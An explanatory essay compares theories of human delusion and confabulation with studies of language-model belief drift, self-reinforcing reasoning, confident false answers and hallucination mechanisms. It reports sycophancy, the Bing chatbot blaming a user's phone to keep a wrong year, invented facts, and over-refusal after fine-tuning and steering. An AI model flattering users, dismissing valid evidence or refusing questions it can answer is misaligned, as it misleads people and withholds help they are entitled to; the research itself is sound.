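If a model's own answers carry no information about the world, its beliefs should not drift as it reads more of them. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked a multiple-choice question once and told the model to answer it repeatedly, in one continuous list. After each answer, they recorded the probability of every option. They then checked whether these probabilities satisfied the martingale property, which also underlies the Martingale Score. Under this property, the probabilities should stay where they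 started when averaged over many lists.

They did not. The average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift also lowered accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when the researchers took its verdict from the lists. Starting each list with five answers that the model had given in separate runs reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced the drift.

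Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. Eight Bs in ten answers, for example, would indicate a preference for B but not certainty. This is a sensible way to use past answers, and it differs from counting each repeat as new evidence, which would push confidence towards certainty. Some of the early drift may also come from the unusual instructions, which included a sample list of arbitrary letters to show the format.

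The test detects some kinds of circularity and misses others. A model that counted its prior twice would go from 70% to 84% in every list, so the average would move and the test would detect it. But the program with the boxes would pass. It starts at 50%, and its first choice moves it to 100% half the time and to 0% the other half, so the average stays at 50% even though every run ends in unfounded certainty. A stable average therefore does not rule out self-delusion, and Kim and colleagues point out that a stable belief can also be false.

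### The wrong loop

A model that treats its own answer as evidence has something like a descending loop, because the answer comes from its stored knowledge. This is the most natural match between circular inference and language models, but the patient data do not favour it as a comparison with delusion. In the 2017 experiment, descending loops were no stronger in patients than in healthy people and were associated with emotional withdrawal, while delusions and hallucinations were associated with ascending loops. In *From hallucinations to synaesthesia*, Back, Bouttier and Denève (2021) attribute psychedelic hallucinations to descending loops and psychosis to ascending ones. If this theoretical proposal is right, a drug state would be the closer human comparison.

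The patients in the marble experiment also behaved differently from Gemma. They relied too much on what they had seen for themselves and too little on other people, whereas Gemma gave far too much weight to an adviser who disagreed with it. A person who responded to contradiction as Gemma did would be easy to talk out of a delusion, unless they were reminded that the idea was their own.

An ascending loop in a language model would have to start from the prompt. For example, a model might summarize a document that contains a false claim, then later treat the document and its own summary as two sources that agree, counting the claim twice. This is plausible, given how readily models adopt a false sentence, but none of these experiments distinguished it from ordinary trust in the document. A version of the Fisher task for language models could estimate both kinds of loop at once.

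Researchers can only infer the brain's proposed echoes from behaviour, but in a language model the loop runs through visible text, and an experimenter can cut it by deleting a line, as Kumaran and colleagues did with "xx". Such a loop can't explain a false answer that the model gives at the start of every fresh conversation, because the model has no earlier answer to reread.

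## Why false beliefs survive contrary evidence

Overweighted priors and echoing circuits could each make someone too sure of a false idea, but neither fully explains why the person stays sure for years, despite arguments, medical tests and everyday experience. Psychiatrists have studied this question much less than how delusions begin. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) identifies 74 models that address why delusions last. Only two focus mainly on that question, and the rest address it as an addition to a theory of how delusions form.

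Many of these models rely on reward. Someone who has had a series of strange and frightening experiences feels relief at finding an explanation, and the relief strengthens their belief in it. A man who thinks that strangers want to hurt him may also stay at home, feel safer there, and never discover that nobody attacks him. Lincoln and colleagues see problems with both ideas. People often lose jobs and relationships because of their delusions, and these losses are large compared with brief relief. Avoidance does not easily explain grandiose delusions, which need not involve fear, and it cannot explain delusions in patients who keep meeting people as usual.

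Another common proposal is that a delusion, once formed, changes how the person interprets new information. Predictive coding models describe this as the effect of a strong high-level prior. One difficulty is that patients with Capgras syndrome sometimes realise briefly that they are wrong. If high-level beliefs shaped perception so powerfully, this insight should change how the supposed imposter looks to them and end the delusion. Other models assume a lasting deficit or bias in reasoning, but Lincoln and colleagues know of no study showing that reducing any such deficit markedly affects whether delusions persist.

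Relief and avoidance have no obvious counterpart in a language model, but an existing belief that changes how evidence is interpreted might have one. According to Lincoln and colleagues, no model satisfactorily explains what happens when a deluded person meets contrary evidence. The clearest proposal for how a belief changes interpretation comes from the study of ordinary and scientific beliefs.

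### Blaming the source

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. He believed in Vulcan until his death, although no such planet exists.

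In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) uses these cases to explain how a belief can survive contrary evidence without any error of reasoning. A belief yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as that no other planet is nearby. When a prediction fails, the belief or at least one auxiliary hypothesis must be false, but the failure does not show which. Bayes' rule assigns most of the blame to whichever was least probable beforehand.

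Suppose a man is 90% sure that his neighbour is spying on him. A police officer investigates and reports that there is no spying. A reliable officer could not give this report if the neighbour were spying. If the report is equally likely in the other three cases, Bayes' rule rules out that case and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 100%. The table shows the result when the man initially thinks the officer is 50% likely to be reliable and when he thinks 95%.

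| Possibility | 50% trust, before | 50% trust, after | 95% trust, before | 95% trust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy, reliable officer | 45% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |
| Spy, unreliable officer | 45% | 81.8% | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| No spy, reliable officer | 5% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 65.5% |
| No spy, unreliable officer | 5% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The first man's belief falls only from 90% to 82%, while his trust in the officer falls from 50% to 9%. The second man's belief falls to 31%. In terms of odds, Gershman's equation becomes

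$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (1 - r)$$

where $r$ is the probability that the officer is reliable if the belief is true. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore just the chance that the officer is unreliable. The first man may look stubborn, but he has broken no rule of inference.

A second report from the same officer would not change his mind, because it would exclude only a possibility that the first report had already excluded. If he gave each of the other officers an independent 50% chance of being reliable, a report from any one of them would halve his odds, and reports from three of them, after the first officer's, would bring his belief down to 36%. But if he thought the officers were working together, all their reports would count as one.

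How far the belief falls also depends on why the officer is unreliable. The example assumes that an unreliable officer would have denied the spying whatever the truth, which describes a corrupt officer better than a careless one. If an unreliable officer answered at random, the man's belief would fall to 75% instead of 82%. Suspecting a conspiracy therefore protects a belief better than suspecting incompetence. Gershman's account depends on explanations like conspiracy, which make the contrary evidence nearly certain, and he argues that people prefer them. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than attributing the failures to chance.

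A patient may trust a doctor about everything except the delusion. This is one objection to any account based on distrust, since distrust should distort many beliefs. The equation allows distrust to be this selective, because $r$ is the reliability the first man would expect from the police if his neighbour really were a spy. He may trust the police in general, but if he thinks the spying would involve a police cover-up, $r$ is low for this question and normal for others.

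Gershman also describes an experiment in which participants chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. In one condition, the experimenters said that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, and in another that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. They did not say when this happened. Participants learned less from finding rocks when a bandit might have put them there, as they should under Bayes' rule. They also showed an overall bias towards good news, which the instructions did not explain. Gershman argues that stubbornness alone does not prove irrationality, since the fault may lie in a person's starting assumptions, but he does not claim that people are fully rational in this respect.

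The same applies to a language model that repeats a false answer after reading a correct document. An experimenter has to know what reliability the model assigns to the document before calling this a failure of inference.

### A separate explanation for each anomaly

Gershman takes the alternative explanations as given. *A generative framework for the study of delusions* (Erdmann and Mathys, 2021) describes a simulated learner that invents its own. The learner receives observations as points on a line and sorts them into groups, each with a single cause. For every new observation, it compares the causes it already knows with a few newly invented ones. A known cause has an advantage that grows with the number of observations it already explains.

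One setting determines how closely the learner expects observations from the same cause to resemble each other. This is a form of precision, but it describes the expected fit between a cause and its effects, not the weight of a prior or of evidence. The closer the fit the learner expects, the more readily it assigns a slightly unusual observation to a new cause instead of adding it to an existing group.

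The first simulation was based on DS, a patient with Capgras syndrome. When researchers showed him photographs of the same woman looking in different directions, he said they showed different women who looked just like each other. The simulated learner inferred one person from such a series when set to a loose fit, but several when set to a close fit.

In the second simulation, each learner already had a belief based on 200 observations and received 50 new ones, many of which did not fit. Both learners used Bayesian inference and differed only in how loosely they expected observations to fit a belief. The learner that expected a loose fit broadened its belief to include many of the misfits. The other gave each misfit its own small explanation and ended up with a narrower, more precise belief than before.

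Erdmann and Mathys give the example of a man who believes that an imposter has replaced his wife. His friends say that she is his wife, she wears a ring with his wife's initials, and she knows things that only his wife could know. Together these facts are overwhelming evidence against his belief. But if he decides that his friends are mistaken, the ring is a copy, and the imposter has done her research, none of them affects his central belief.

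The simulation shows that a single fault could both produce and maintain a delusion, whereas two-factor theory requires a separate failure to reject the idea. It does not show that patients have this fault, as Erdmann and Mathys have not estimated the setting from anyone's behaviour. They consider the usual laboratory tasks too restrictive for this. Their account seems to suit some delusions better than others. A learner that expects a close fit produces many unconnected explanations, but some patients build an elaborate system and take every new event as confirmation of the same plot. Lincoln and colleagues think even their own combination of many models cannot properly explain such systems.

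### What patients do with contrary evidence

Researchers usually measure this in the laboratory with a test for the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, the tendency to keep an interpretation after further information has made it implausible. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* gives an example. Participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate how plausible several interpretations are, such as that she is nervous about an exam or worried about her ill mother. They then read two more statements and rate the interpretations again after each. The last statement is that Jenny can't wait for morning, which makes it most likely that she is excited about Christmas. Someone with the bias keeps giving high ratings to the exam or the ill mother.

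People with schizophrenia and current delusions show more of this bias than healthy people, but the evidence is weak. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, reviewed 16 meta-analyses and found effects of this bias ranging from fairly small to fairly large. They rated the evidence only poor or poor to moderate because the samples were small, the estimates were imprecise and the analyses had not allowed for other differences between the groups. The evidence was better for a broader trait called belief inflexibility, which was clearly related to how convinced patients were of their delusions. However, some measures of inflexibility come from an interview that asks patients whether they could be mistaken about the delusion, so they partly measure conviction itself.

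The bias may also extend to supporting evidence. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a study that included 43 patients with delusions. Severely deluded patients rated refuted interpretations too high, but they also rated the confirmed interpretation too low. They seemed to underuse new information whether it supported or contradicted an interpretation. We would instead expect someone protecting a favourite idea to welcome support for it.

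In an experiment on taking advice, *Belief Revision and Delusions* found no sign that patients with schizophrenia discounted advice more than other people, even when they had been confident of their first answer. In those cases, patients gave advice an average weight of 0.24 and controls 0.09, where 0 means ignoring it, but only 15 patients and 17 controls had enough confident answers for this comparison. An earlier study by Woodward and colleagues had found the bias against disconfirmatory evidence only for strongly held beliefs, which few people have about the answers to a laboratory quiz.

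People might also keep false beliefs because they do not look for further information. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) tested this in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* by letting participants skip the later, clearer versions of a blurred picture. Those with more psychosis-like traits searched for information normally but were worse at revising their interpretations, so their difficulty, at least in this task, was in using the evidence.

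*Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether belief updating is linked to conviction. The study included 75 patients who had recently been in hospital with psychosis and 70 people without such an illness. The patients' results on a large set of tests fell into four groups: belief updating, self-reported biases, mood and general ability. Only belief updating was related to how firmly patients held their main delusion. The relationship was modest and narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.060). Belief updating did not predict conviction on a questionnaire about a wider range of unusual beliefs.

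### First impressions and false alarms

The order in which evidence arrives may also matter, although it should not if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose three clues support a belief and three oppose it, each by 3 to 1. The clues cancel out, so someone who starts out 50% confident in the belief should end up 50% confident. But if the supporting clues come first and each clue counts only 80% as much as the one before, the person ends up 79% confident. Psychologists call this greater weight on early evidence a primacy bias.

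Lincoln and colleagues cite a proposal by Ashinoff, Singletary, Baker and Horga that overweighted high-level priors produce a primacy bias in people with delusions, so that early interpretations dominate later evidence. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* compared the weight that people gave to early and late evidence, and to evidence against their current beliefs. People more prone to psychosis weighted evidence differently from people less prone to it. Primacy could explain why a delusion persists without assuming that the person has a motive for protecting it, but it does not explain why the first interpretation was strange.

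Fineberg and Corlett suggest that delusions protect the mind from growing uncertainty. If the brain keeps producing false prediction errors, a person who revised their beliefs after each one would become less and less certain about everything. A delusion that explains all the errors in advance stops this process. On this view, an inflexible belief is a reasonable response to false prediction errors, and giving it up may do more harm than keeping it.

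In one of the two models that deal mainly with persistence, Corlett and colleagues suggested in 2009 how the same prediction errors could strengthen the delusion. When people recall a memory, it briefly becomes open to change before the brain stores it again. A false prediction error might remind a patient of the delusion without providing evidence against it, and each reminder would then strengthen it. In healthy learning, people learn through a competing process called extinction that an expected event no longer follows its signal. Lincoln and colleagues cite a finding that people with delusions are worse at recalling what they learned through extinction. But researchers still cannot say when a reminder will strengthen a memory and when it will help to weaken it, so the model's main claim is hard to test.

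A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it does not store its memories again. It also has no obvious equivalent of a constant stream of false alarms. Primacy and blaming sources are easier to look for, because both would appear in the model's responses to text.

### High confidence in false answers

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the psychiatric term and defined an "LLM delusion" as a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. Their measures of confidence included the probability of the words in the answer, the agreement between repeated answers, the probability that the model calls its answer true, and the confidence the model states as a percentage. The table shows what share of wrong answers counted as delusions on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge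 questions.

| Model | Word probability | Agreement | Judged true | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |

These numbers do not show that the model held some errors with abnormal conviction. If a model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, its wrong answers would have the same spread of confidence as its correct ones, and about half of them would exceed the average for correct answers. A share of 25% therefore shows that confidence was a useful warning of error, and a share of 50% could mean that it was useless.

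The share of errors with above-average confidence can be far above half just because of how the confidence scores are distributed. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in nine answers out of ten and 50% in the tenth, whether it is right or wrong. Its average confidence is then 90.5%, and nine tenths of its errors exceed that average. Xu and colleagues also replaced each confidence score with its rank, which reduces this problem. For answers that the model judged true, the share then dropped from 71.9% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 77.8% to 31.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The share based on Mistral's stated confidence hardly changed, probably because Mistral stated almost the same confidence for every answer.

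Xu and colleagues then tested whether these errors are harder to remove than others. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to say "I don't know" if it had any doubt, it declined to answer 23.5% of the questions that had produced delusions and 51.6% of those that had produced other errors. They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 questions, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". When these replacements made up half of the training data, the refusal rates were 72.7% for delusions and 91.3% for other errors. But the model also declined to answer 57% of all questions, including many it had previously answered correctly.

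In a third test, the researchers showed models their own answers, asked them to reflect, and told them to reply "I insist" only if they found nothing to improve. The models gave this reply more often for delusions than for other errors. They received no new evidence, so a confident model had no reason to become less confident. One would expect all three results if the confidence scores measured confidence. A sound reasoner who had learned a wrong date at school would also be slow to say "I don't know" and would stand by the date when asked to think again.

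Xu and colleagues ran the test closest to the clinical definition and got a different result. They gave three models 20 relevant passages for each question. The share of questions that produced delusions, meaning high-confidence errors, fell by 65% in Llama, 68% in Qwen2.5-7B and 72% in Mistral, while the share that produced other errors fell by 68%, 69% and 55%. The delusions therefore responded to evidence about as well as the other errors did. The researchers compared overall rates, not individual answers, so a few delusions may have been exceptionally resistant, but as a group they lack the resistance to evidence that defines a clinical delusion.

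### Reasoning towards the first opinion

A model can also grow more confident as it reasons. The Martingale Score (He et al.) measures this. It should be zero for a sound reasoner and is positive for one that tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. If the score is 0.1, two opinions that start 50 percentage points apart will be, on average, 5 points further apart after one step of reasoning.

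The researchers had six models forecast real events, discuss contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decide whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, estimated how strongly each step of the reasoning supported the claim. Its estimates agreed well with those of two human readers.

When a model reasoned alone, its score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions, meaning that it tended to move towards its first opinion. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions about papers and 0.103 for contested opinions, so the models moved further where answers were harder to check. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

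Instructions had little effect overall. The average score was 0.075 with no instructions, 0.072 when the researchers asked for critical thinking and 0.082 when they told the models to favour their first opinion. The margins of error on these averages were between 0.014 and 0.018, so the differences could be due to chance. In the decisions about papers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had clearly negative scores when told to favour their first opinion, the opposite of what the instruction should have produced, so the score may not always measure entrenchment.

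The starting confidence is also questionable. He and colleagues took it from the beginning of the model's text, but writers often open cautiously and state their conclusion firmly at the end. A model that imitated this habit would have a positive score even if its view of the question never changed. The accuracy results suggest that style doesn't fully explain the scores. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, and at a score of 0.04, forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues did not find the same relationship for decisions about papers, where the right answer is a matter of opinion.

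The researchers examined how models handle their own reasoning and left how they respond to new outside evidence for future work. A model with a positive score therefore resembles a person who talks themselves into an idea, but the score does not show that the model would ignore a good counterargument.

### Giving way and explaining away

Language models often yield too readily when someone disagrees with them. The paper by He and colleagues itself lists sycophancy (putting pleasing the user before the truth) and a tendency to follow the majority of a group among the known failures of these models. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma moved more than twice as far as it should have when an adviser disagreed with it. This overreaction is hard to reconcile with a general bias against contrary evidence.

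A model is sometimes right to give way when a user objects, because an objection is some evidence of an error. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so that an objection is six times as likely when the answer is wrong. After an objection, a model that was 90% sure should fall to 60% and keep its answer, while one that was 80% sure should fall to 40% and change it. Sycophancy is a larger change in confidence than the objection justifies, or a change that depends on the user's insistence rather than their reasons.

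A sycophantic reply is also weak evidence of what the model has stored. A patient may agree with a doctor to end an argument and still hold the delusion the next day. Similarly, a model may accept a correction for the rest of a conversation and repeat the original error in a new one, because the correction did not change its weights. The error then persists across conversations even though the model did not resist the evidence.

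Language models sometimes reject correct evidence by blaming its source. In February 2023, a user posted screenshots in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that something was wrong with the phone. This explanation is an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind Gershman describes. The example is a single conversation with an early system, so it does not show that such replies are common.

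The calculation for the police officer also applies to the phone. A model whose training text ended in 2022 might reasonably have started out 90% sure that it was still 2022. Phones show the right year far more than 99% of the time, but even at 99%, the phone's date should have reduced the model's confidence to about 8%. To remain 82% sure, the model would have had to assume that if it were still 2022, the phone would show the wrong year about half the time.

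Blaming a source is a sign of faulty inference only if the reasoner rates that source as reliable in other circumstances. An experimenter could first ask a model how likely a phone is to show the wrong year, then check whether its confidence about the year falls by the corresponding amount when a phone contradicts it. With a person who has a persecutory delusion, the experimenter would need to ask how reliable the person would expect the source to be if the persecution were real. Someone who believes in a powerful enough conspiracy can consistently answer that it would not be reliable at all.

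## The failure to check a false idea

A false belief can survive because a person distrusts whoever contradicts it, or because the process that should have rejected it has failed. Two-factor theory holds that a delusion needs two faults, one that suggests the false idea and another that prevents its rejection. Neuropsychologists similarly explain confabulation as the result of patients not properly checking their memories. Language models have internal signals that act as a crude check on their answers, and researchers have traced how one of these signals goes wrong.

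### Why a wife might seem like a stranger

The standard example of two-factor theory is Capgras syndrome, the belief that an imposter has replaced a loved one. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* explains that the most influential account assumes people recognise faces by two routes. One route identifies the face consciously, and the other produces an emotional response without awareness, which researchers measure through tiny changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. Some people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage still respond more strongly to familiar ones. Researchers predicted and later confirmed the reverse pattern in Capgras patients, who recognise the face but lack the emotional response.

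Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, cite four studies in which Capgras patients had no stronger autonomic responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. They imagine a man whose stroke has disconnected his face recognition from his autonomic nervous system. He walks into his kitchen, sees his wife and has no autonomic response to her face. The lack of response would make sense if the woman were a stranger who looked like his wife. Coltheart and colleagues think the man makes this whole inference unconsciously, because people are not aware of their autonomic responses, and that the first thing he notices is the thought that this is not his wife.

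The missing response cannot be the whole cause. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also fail to respond more strongly to familiar faces, yet they correctly identify their families. Coltheart and colleagues find the same pattern in six other delusions. For example, some patients with a paralysed left arm believe that it belongs to someone else, but many others with the same paralysis do not. A general loss of autonomic responses might suggest to a person that they are dead, which some patients do believe, but people with autonomic failure usually know that they are alive. (Nobody had yet measured autonomic responses in patients who believe they are dead, so this example is more speculative.)

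People with phantom limbs or tinnitus also have compelling false experiences, but they easily reject the obvious explanation. The second fault is supposed to explain the difference. Coltheart and colleagues describe it as a failure to revise existing beliefs when new evidence arrives. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* describes another version, in which the fault lies in a rapid, automatic check that normally marks ideas as right or as needing further attention.

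### How improbable is an imposter?

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayes' rule to argue that the man's first inference is sound. Suppose he initially gives a probability of 1% to the idea that the woman is a stranger. If she is, the probability of a missing response is 99.9%, and if she is his wife it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 999. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 999 \approx 10$$

or a probability of 91%. On this account, the ventromedial patients also conclude at first that they are looking at a stranger. They then meet contrary evidence, such as the wife's ring and the word of friends, and change their minds. Capgras patients do not.

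Coltheart and colleagues go beyond attributing this failure to a strong prior. A man who is 99% sure that the woman is a stranger should not expect evidence like the ring and what his friends say. If this evidence has a probability of 1% when she is a stranger and 90% when she is his wife, he should give it a probability of just under 2% beforehand. But once he has seen the ring and heard his friends, he should accept that this evidence has occurred and update his belief. Capgras patients seem not to treat such observations as facts that need explaining. They often explain them away by confabulating, for example by describing nonexistent differences between the "stranger" and their real wife.

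McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, objects that the prior is far too high. A man who saw his wife once a day and gave a 1% probability to an imposter each time would expect more than three imposters a year. McKay substitutes a prior of 0.027%, which is still generous because it implies an imposter about once every ten years. With the same evidence, the probability that the woman is a stranger reaches only 21%, so a sound reasoner would conclude that she was his wife.

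McKay also doubts the order of events. If the second fault stops patients from revising beliefs, it must begin after the man has adopted the imposter idea but before anyone has talked him out of it. If it began earlier, he would have ignored the missing response as well. It is also unclear why ventromedial patients would believe their friends. Their response is still missing, and if its absence outweighed the wife's own word, it might outweigh their friends' word too.

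McKay proposes a different second fault, a bias towards whatever explains the evidence best, however improbable it was beforehand. With two possible explanations, this bias moves each prior a fraction $x$ of the way towards one half:

$$P'(h) = P(h) - x\left(P(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

| | Prior for a stranger | Bias $x$ | Probability after the missing response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coltheart and colleagues | 1% | 0 | 91% |
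| McKay, without bias | 0.027% | 0 | 21% |
| McKay, with bias | 0.027% | 0.02 | 91% |

A bias of 0.02 is enough because it raises the prior from 0.027% to about 1%, nearly the figure McKay had rejected. The same bias would raise a prior of 30% only to 30.4%. This difference may help answer a common objection to two-factor theory. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* points out that a bias in reasoning should affect all of a patient's beliefs, but several patients are strikingly normal outside their delusion. A bias that matters only for very improbable ideas with strong apparent support would rarely be noticeable.

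However, McKay's bias explains why someone adopts a delusion better than why they keep it. Suppose, as in the example above, that the ring and the friends' testimony are together 90 times as probable if the woman is the man's wife. Even with the bias, his confidence in the delusion would then fall from 91% to about 9%. Seeing her face again could restore the delusion, but only if he treated the missing response as new evidence each time, even though the same injury always causes it. That would be a further fault, similar to the repeated counting in circular inference.

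### One fault or two

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s that one fault is enough to produce a delusion. He held that deluded people reason much as everyone else does, including scientists, but have extraordinary experiences to explain. According to *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, two-factor theory is probably the orthodox view today, although one of the paper's authors considers it unmotivated and one-factor theory the better default. The paper distinguishes three versions of the second fault: a bias, a deficit, and an error in using an intact ability. This variety suggests that researchers agree more about the need for a second fault than about what it is.

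One-factor theorists have to explain why the ventromedial patients lacked the response to faces but had no delusion. McKay, who supports two factors, acknowledges that the missing response may not have been striking enough in these patients to produce one. Corlett has also questioned how well they match Capgras patients, because the damage that abolished their response to faces had much broader effects. McKay replied that two-factor theorists already knew this. Corlett (2019) then accepted that McKay's reply had weakened some of his points but said he had not updated his beliefs.

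Corlett's account relies on false prediction errors, which may disturb perception and belief together. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* calls the case for two factors compelling but says the conflict between the two theories is more apparent than real, because they describe different levels. McKay suggests they might fit together if a lost response to faces produces a prediction error and the second fault amplifies it, so that the patient pays too much attention to the missing response. But if both faults make the same signal stronger, either might be enough on its own. Corlett and colleagues have in fact reported Capgras syndrome in a healthy volunteer who took ketamine.

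Coltheart and colleagues discuss a patient known as AR, whose case is part of the evidence that the second fault is separate. A stroke in the right half of AR's brain had paralysed her left arm, and she believed that the arm was her mother's. During a routine test, doctors put ice water in her left ear, which activates parts of the right half of the brain, including the frontal lobe. She then acknowledged the arm as her own, but two hours later the delusion had returned. Coltheart and colleagues infer that her ability to revise beliefs was weak rather than absent. This could also explain why most of her beliefs were normal, since a weak check can still reject a passing odd idea but may fail when damage keeps producing misleading evidence.

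Researchers have not settled where in the brain this check might happen. Coltheart and colleagues suggest the outer side of the right frontal lobe. In *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, Gerrans (2014) favours the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies in that area. In *Aberrant Functional Connectivity Between Regions Involved in Belief Evaluation*, Panikratova, Abdullina and colleagues (2024) cite evidence for a lower part of the right frontal lobe and the nearby insula. Timing would be a more decisive test. Coltheart and colleagues predict that ventromedial patients should briefly take their spouse for a stranger just after the injury, whereas McKay's account predicts that they never do. Neither side had evidence from patients examined that early.

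### Checking a memory

The idea of a quick sense that something is right comes from research on confabulation. In Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa's account, a cue such as a question automatically brings a memory to mind. The person immediately feels that the memory is right or wrong, and can then check it more slowly against other knowledge. Henry, who said he had been married for four months, should have felt that something was wrong or noticed that his answer conflicted with having four children. De Boer and colleagues describe this checking process as an editor that compares a retrieved memory with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task.

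Armin Schnider proposes a more specific fault. He thinks a filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, normally suppresses memories that do not concern the present. The retired psychiatrist he described, who thought she worked at the hospital, had a genuine memory of seeing patients, but it belonged to an earlier part of her life. To test for this fault, Schnider and his colleagues show people a series of pictures and ask which ones appear more than once. Later they show the same pictures again and ask only about repetitions within the new series. Patients who act on their confabulations wrongly pick many pictures that they remember from the first series. Other patients with severe memory loss may recognise fewer repetitions, but they make far fewer of these errors. As confabulating patients recovered, they also stopped confusing the two series, which strengthens the evidence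 for a link.

Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2006) challenged this explanation in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*. They found that patients who did not confabulate could also confuse old and current memories, so this confusion alone cannot cause confabulation. They attributed confabulation to several failures in retrieving and monitoring memories, including misplaced confidence in false ones. Moscovitch and Melo had earlier reported that confabulating patients also invent historical events, which is hard to explain as confusion between different times in their own lives. A failure of Schnider's filter may explain confabulation in patients who act on an outdated memory, and a wider failure of monitoring in those who also invent historical events.

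A third explanation concerns source monitoring, the ability to tell whether a memory came from an event, a story, a dream or one's own imagination. In *Confabulation, memory deficits, and frontal dysfunction*, Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor (1997) tested this ability in GS, a patient who confabulated. He was poor at identifying where information had come from, but so were patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. GS differed from them in combining poor memory for his own life with a tendency to imagine events in unusual detail. Poor source monitoring may therefore do little harm unless a person also produces vivid false ideas. Two-factor theory relies on similar reasoning.

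In all three accounts, the false content is distinct from the failure to check it. De Boer and colleagues argue that language models lack a comparable check, because ChatGPT cannot verify facts in real time, does not reliably track where its information came from, and has only rudimentary self-monitoring. This is largely true of formal verification, unless the system can search for sources. But something inside a model could still distinguish familiar topics from unfamiliar ones.

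### A familiar name and an invented paper

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma 2 models have some features that are active mainly for names the model knows and others that are active mainly for names it doesn't. The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders, using the names of sports players, films, cities and songs, sorted by whether the model could recall facts about them. The features distinguished known from unknown names across all four categories. When the researchers steered the chat model by strengthening the feature for unknown names, it refused to answer questions about subjects it knew. It refused less often, and invented facts about unknown subjects, when they strengthened the feature for known names. Strengthening random features did not have the same effect.

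The researchers had found the features in versions of the models without chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline questions may therefore use a distinction it had already learned from predicting text. A text about a famous player is more likely than one about an unknown player to continue with facts the model has seen before.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's computations with features they could interpret, then mapped how these features influence one another. One group of features promotes a refusal by default when a user asks a question. Familiar names activate features for known answers, which suppress the refusal. The model therefore answers basketball when asked what sport Michael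 Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model said he played chess.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave it the option of saying that it didn't know. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. They explain the error roughly as follows:

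1. The question activates the features that promote a refusal.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it activates the features for known names and answers.
3. Those features suppress the refusal, although the model has apparently not learned which papers he wrote.
4. Other features connect Karpathy with his field and make the title of a famous paper in that field more probable.
5. The model gives that title as its answer.

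The model refused to answer the same question about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson. The signal thus appears to reflect whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has stored the particular fact. The map of features only approximates the model, so it may leave out other influences on the answer.

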